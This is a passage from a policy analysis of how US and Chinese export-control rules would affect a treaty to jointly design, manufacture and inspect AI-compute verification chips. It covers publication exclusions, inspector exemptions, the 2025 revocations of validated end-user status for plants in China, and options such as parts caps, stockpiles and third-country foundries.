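The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines exports broadly. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending a circuit file from California to Shanghai is an export, and so is showing it to a Chinese engineer in California. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, and its destination is the country where the engineer most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A foreigner can also receive technology by looking at equipment or talking to someone, in any country.

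Most knowledge about designing a mature-node chip falls under a catch-all entry on the control list, and sharing it with an engineer in China normally requires no licence unless the engineer's employer is on the Entity List. Encryption is more difficult because it has its own entries. These exempt functions used only for authentication or digital signatures, so they might not cover a chip that only signed power readings. They probably would cover a chip like OpenTitan, which also has hardware for encrypting data.

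US export rules can also apply to the design abroad. If a Chinese team builds controlled American encryption technology into its own, the result is subject to US rules however small the American share is. China might then need US permission to pass the design documents on to Russia, for example.

### Why publication changes the answer

These rules don't cover technology once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely, for instance because it is on an open website or was presented at a public conference. The exclusion also covers drafts that authors send to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, if they intend to make the information public once the draft is accepted. The exclusion exists because a licence can't keep a rival from learning what anyone can download. Sharing technology within a closed group gives its members something that outsiders lack, so it legally counts as a transfer.

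| Way of working | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Engineers post the whole design online | Outside the rules, after a notification for encryption source code |
| Engineers exchange drafts of a paper they intend to publish | Generally outside the rules, but encryption code needs separate care |
| A closed group writes a standard it intends to publish | Outside the rules for ordinary and cryptographic technology |
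| A closed group develops a design that will stay secret | Inside the rules, and the encryption technology may need a licence |

Encryption software stays under control even after publication until its developers send an email notification about the source code, according to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*. This applies to code on a disc, but the same code printed in a book is outside the rules without any notification. It isn't obvious whether a circuit description counts as software or as technology, for which publication alone is enough. Sending the email would be an easy way to avoid the question.

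The exclusion for standards, in the third row of the table, is probably the most useful for a treaty. It covers developing a standard, implementing it and checking whether products conform to it. A treaty working group could therefore meet in private, exchange cryptographic technology and publish the specification at the end. The parties should commit to publication at the start, because under a similar exclusion for fundamental research, results become subject to the rules once the researchers decide to keep them confidential.

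Some material will not fit any of these exclusions. Process design kits and licensed IP blocks are usually closed, and the parties may want to keep details of the tamper sensors secret. The practical solution is to share the specification, the logic and the tests, and let each state do its own layout, as the paired design already requires.

Some kinds of help may be illegal even when the information involved is excluded from the rules. US citizens and companies, wherever they work, face separate limits on supporting certain foreign military-intelligence users. If a Chinese security agency covered by these limits supplied the engineers, the American team might need a licence even for work on a published design.

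Publishing the design does not exempt the finished chip from export controls either. BIS treats a product that contains open-source encryption code as a new item and assesses it as a whole. In the paired design, each bloc's chips go into the other bloc's data centres, so the United States would have to export its verification chips to China, perhaps by the hundred thousand. BIS can authorise some encryption products for sensitive government users through licensing arrangements, but these expire after four years and would need repeated renewal under a long treaty.

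### The same problem in China

Chinese law could stop Chinese engineers from sharing their side of the design. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technical data as well as goods. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so sharing controlled data with a foreigner at a meeting in Beijing could count as an export. The Cryptography Law, also in force since 2020, allows the government to control exports of commercial encryption that affects national security. Its exemption for mass-market consumer products is unlikely to cover a treaty chip.

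China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that need permission for export. The 2020 revision added the design of cryptographic chips, including their security design, an entry that comes close to describing joint work on the example chip. Later revisions may have changed the details.

It is less clear how much publication would help. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes the source code of XiangShan, a RISC-V processor, so Beijing evidently tolerates some open chip design. But a security processor for state use is more sensitive. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users could also apply if the Pentagon employed the US team. The simplest solution would be for each government to issue a standing authorisation before work starts, naming the institutions and the kinds of files they may exchange.

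### Exceptions written for inspectors

US law already exempts some exports that support arms control. *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, part of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), contains three provisions that could serve as models.

| Provision | Recipient | Covers technology? | Excludes controlled encryption? | Open to listed fab tools for China? |
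|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or its European counterpart | No | Yes | No |
| Chemical weapons inspections | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Yes, for upkeep, training and inspections | Not in its list of exclusions | No |
| US government programmes with foreign governments | Those named in a written authorisation | Yes | Not in its general conditions | Yes |

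The last column comes from eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, which rules out nearly every license exception for listed fab tools going to China, including the exception that usually covers one-for-one replacement of parts.

Under the nuclear provision, a company can send a monitoring camera to the IAEA in Vienna without a licence, and the agency can take it to a plant in any country. The IAEA has to keep control of the camera or otherwise safeguard it, and normally returns it to one of its own offices when it is no longer needed. A similar clause for a chip treaty would have to drop the nuclear provision's exclusion of encryption items, since the verification chip is likely to be one.

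Looking at American equipment can count as receiving technology, so a foreign chip inspector, like a chemical weapons inspector, could need a licence to tour a plant. The chemical weapons provision exempts what inspectors see and hear at a site. But it does not cover samples they collect in the United States, and chip inspectors would need to take samples to a laboratory.

Both provisions assume that an international body controls the equipment. A treaty plant would need etchers and scanners for years, and the inspected state would normally own them. The inspectorate could instead own the machines and lend them to the plant, which would be closer to these precedents. The state would then depend on the inspectorate instead of the toolmaker's government.

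The provision for joint government programmes fits better. It can cover an agreement with a foreign government if the agreement is in force and US law authorises it. The responsible American agency must have a contract with the exporter and authorise it in writing, naming the items and the recipients. The US government would in effect be ordering an etcher for a Chinese plant, which is legally possible but politically awkward.

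This alone would not deliver a scanner, because the Dutch and Japanese governments would still apply their own rules. For Russia, the embargo rules would also have to list the exception as available. BIS can withdraw any exception without notice and order back a shipment in transit. An exception in the regulations also cannot override a statute, which would include the MATCH Act if it passes without an exemption for treaties.

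### What happened to the Nanjing plant's permission

The United States has also given permissions to whole plants. Under the validated end-user programme, created in 2007, an approved plant can receive specified goods without its suppliers applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs* lists conditions that look much like a basic inspection regime: the plant must keep records of the goods, use them only for civil purposes, not move them to unapproved sites and let US officials visit.

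The committee that decides which plants get permission includes the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments. It must vote unanimously to approve a plant but can remove one by majority vote, according to the rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

In August 2025, BIS announced the end of this status for foreign-owned chip plants in China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argues that the programme put American companies at a disadvantage, since no US-owned plant had the same privilege. It does not accuse the plants of diverting anything. BIS said it would grant licences for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

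The formal rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), named plants belonging to Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, whose Dalian business SK Hynix had bought. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per form. The estimate leaves out the wait for an answer, which is a more serious burden than the paperwork.

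TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status in a separate decision, which Fortune (2025) reported in September. The plant makes 16-nanometre chips, and in 2021 TSMC announced an expansion there for 28-nanometre ones, so it is the kind of plant that could make the finest version of the example chip. But its 16-nanometre production counts as advanced under US rules, which helps explain why it needed a permission that a plant making only 28-nanometre chips mostly would not need.

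The withdrawal did not stop production. TSMC received an annual licence for Nanjing before the old status expired on 31 December 2025, and told Reuters that the licence ensured uninterrupted operation (Jin and Lee (2025), in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*). Under this licence, the plant's suppliers don't need individual ones. TSMC now depends on a decision every year, but it can absorb that risk better than most companies, since Nanjing brought in only about 2.4% of its 2024 revenue, according to heise's *Fab in China*.

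SK Hynix has had more trouble getting permission to install American tools in an empty cleanroom at its memory plant in Dalian. It argues that this is not expansion because it built the room in 2023. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the tools by early November, after nearly ten meetings since late August. The company was also still negotiating its 2027 licence for maintaining the plant.

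Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, sees the dispute as a sign that Washington burdens the companies whose investment it wants. For a treaty plant, the more immediate concern is that replacing a worn-out scanner with a faster one could count as either maintenance or expansion. An agreement would avoid that argument by limiting how many wafers the plant can process per year and letting it choose its machines within that limit.

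### A named plant under inspection

The treaty parties could name one plant, list the tools it may receive and station inspectors there. People who favour strict controls would object that the plant has far too much capacity. A scanner printing 275 wafers an hour could make 2.4 million passes in a year. The highest estimate for a million example chips is 128,000 passes, about 5% of that, so the other 95% of the scanner's capacity could be used for advanced chips.

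Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some machines so that they produce only the agreed design unless an international representative authorises another. They also suggest cameras, background checks on staff and a resident inspector from each major bloc. Controlling the masks might be easier than modifying the machines. Inspectors could lock up the approved masks and compare the scanner's log with the number of wafers. The plant could also sell other mature chips if inspectors checked those masks too.

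As the Nanjing case shows, a plant can lose its permission without breaking the rules. The treaty could reverse the American voting rule for these permissions, so that permission continues unless both sides agree to end it. It could also require notice before permission ends. The plants that lost their status in 2025 had 120 days to obtain licences. A wafer usually spends two or three months in production, so 120 days is roughly enough to finish one run on a working line, but not to set up a new line.

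### A capped supply of parts

If the state already has the machines, the treaty could allow only a fixed number of replacement parts. Even one part can support a lot of production. Suppose a laser chamber lasts 30 billion pulses. Printing a million large chips at 80% yield takes about 6.3 billion pulses, which leaves enough for about 300,000 more wafer passes. If an advanced wafer needs 60 immersion passes and holds 60 accelerator-sized chips, those passes could produce 5,000 wafers, or 300,000 accelerators before losses to defects.

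A cap on the number of parts is therefore too loose without a check on their use. The supplier could fit each chamber to a scanner with a known serial number, read its pulse counter at every visit and take the old chamber back before supplying another. Inspectors would compare the count with the plant's output of verification chips.

The supplier's government could still refuse the next delivery. One spare chamber stored at the plant would cover nearly five such runs, but many other parts can fail. The cap should therefore allow a complete set of critical spares at the start, even though this increases what the state could divert.

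### A stockpile

Companies already respond to uncertain permissions by buying early. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both South Korean companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese memory plants through 2027 as future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. A treaty could permit similar early purchases of equipment for making the verification chip.

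The risk depends on what the state stores. It could use spare scanners to make advanced chips, so inspectors would have to seal them and check the seals. The state can break the seals and take the machines if they are stored on its own territory, and if they are stored abroad, the host government can refuse to release them.

Finished verification chips are much safer to store, because they are of little use for training AI. The wafers for a million small chips fit in seven standard containers. Withdrawing an export permission later would not affect chips already in storage.

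A stockpile's weakness is that a flaw may be discovered after production. Chipmakers sometimes prepare for this by scattering unused gates across a chip and storing some wafers before adding the wiring. Engineers can then correct certain mistakes by changing a few wiring masks. If the correction involves only the coarser upper layers, finishing the stored wafers would not require an immersion scanner, even for the 28-nanometre version. This wouldn't fix every flaw, but it would make a stockpile more useful over a long treaty.

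### A third-country foundry

A state could instead order its chips from a foundry in a country that both sides accept. The state would receive no controlled tools, so the main diversion risk is that it uses the order to obtain a different, more powerful chip. A published design makes this easy to check, because the foundry and the inspectors can compare the submitted layout with the agreed one.

US rules would still cover the foundry if it used American tools. Under the rule of 19 November, foundries can no longer rely on the performance their customers state (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments almost immediately, according to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. TSMC's pause applied to restricted orders at 16 nanometres and below.

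A later rule could also cover 28-nanometre chips, and some Entity List customers already face limits on foreign-made chips. An industry source quoted by 박 thought that Washington would probably license ordinary smartphone chips, but that waiting for a licence could still disrupt production. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the foundry to deliver several years' supply before the treaty takes full effect.

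Ordering the chips from a foundry gives the state the least independence. The state has to trust the foundry to use the right masks and ship the right chips, although its own inspectors could watch production and take samples. This option would therefore suit Russia better than China.
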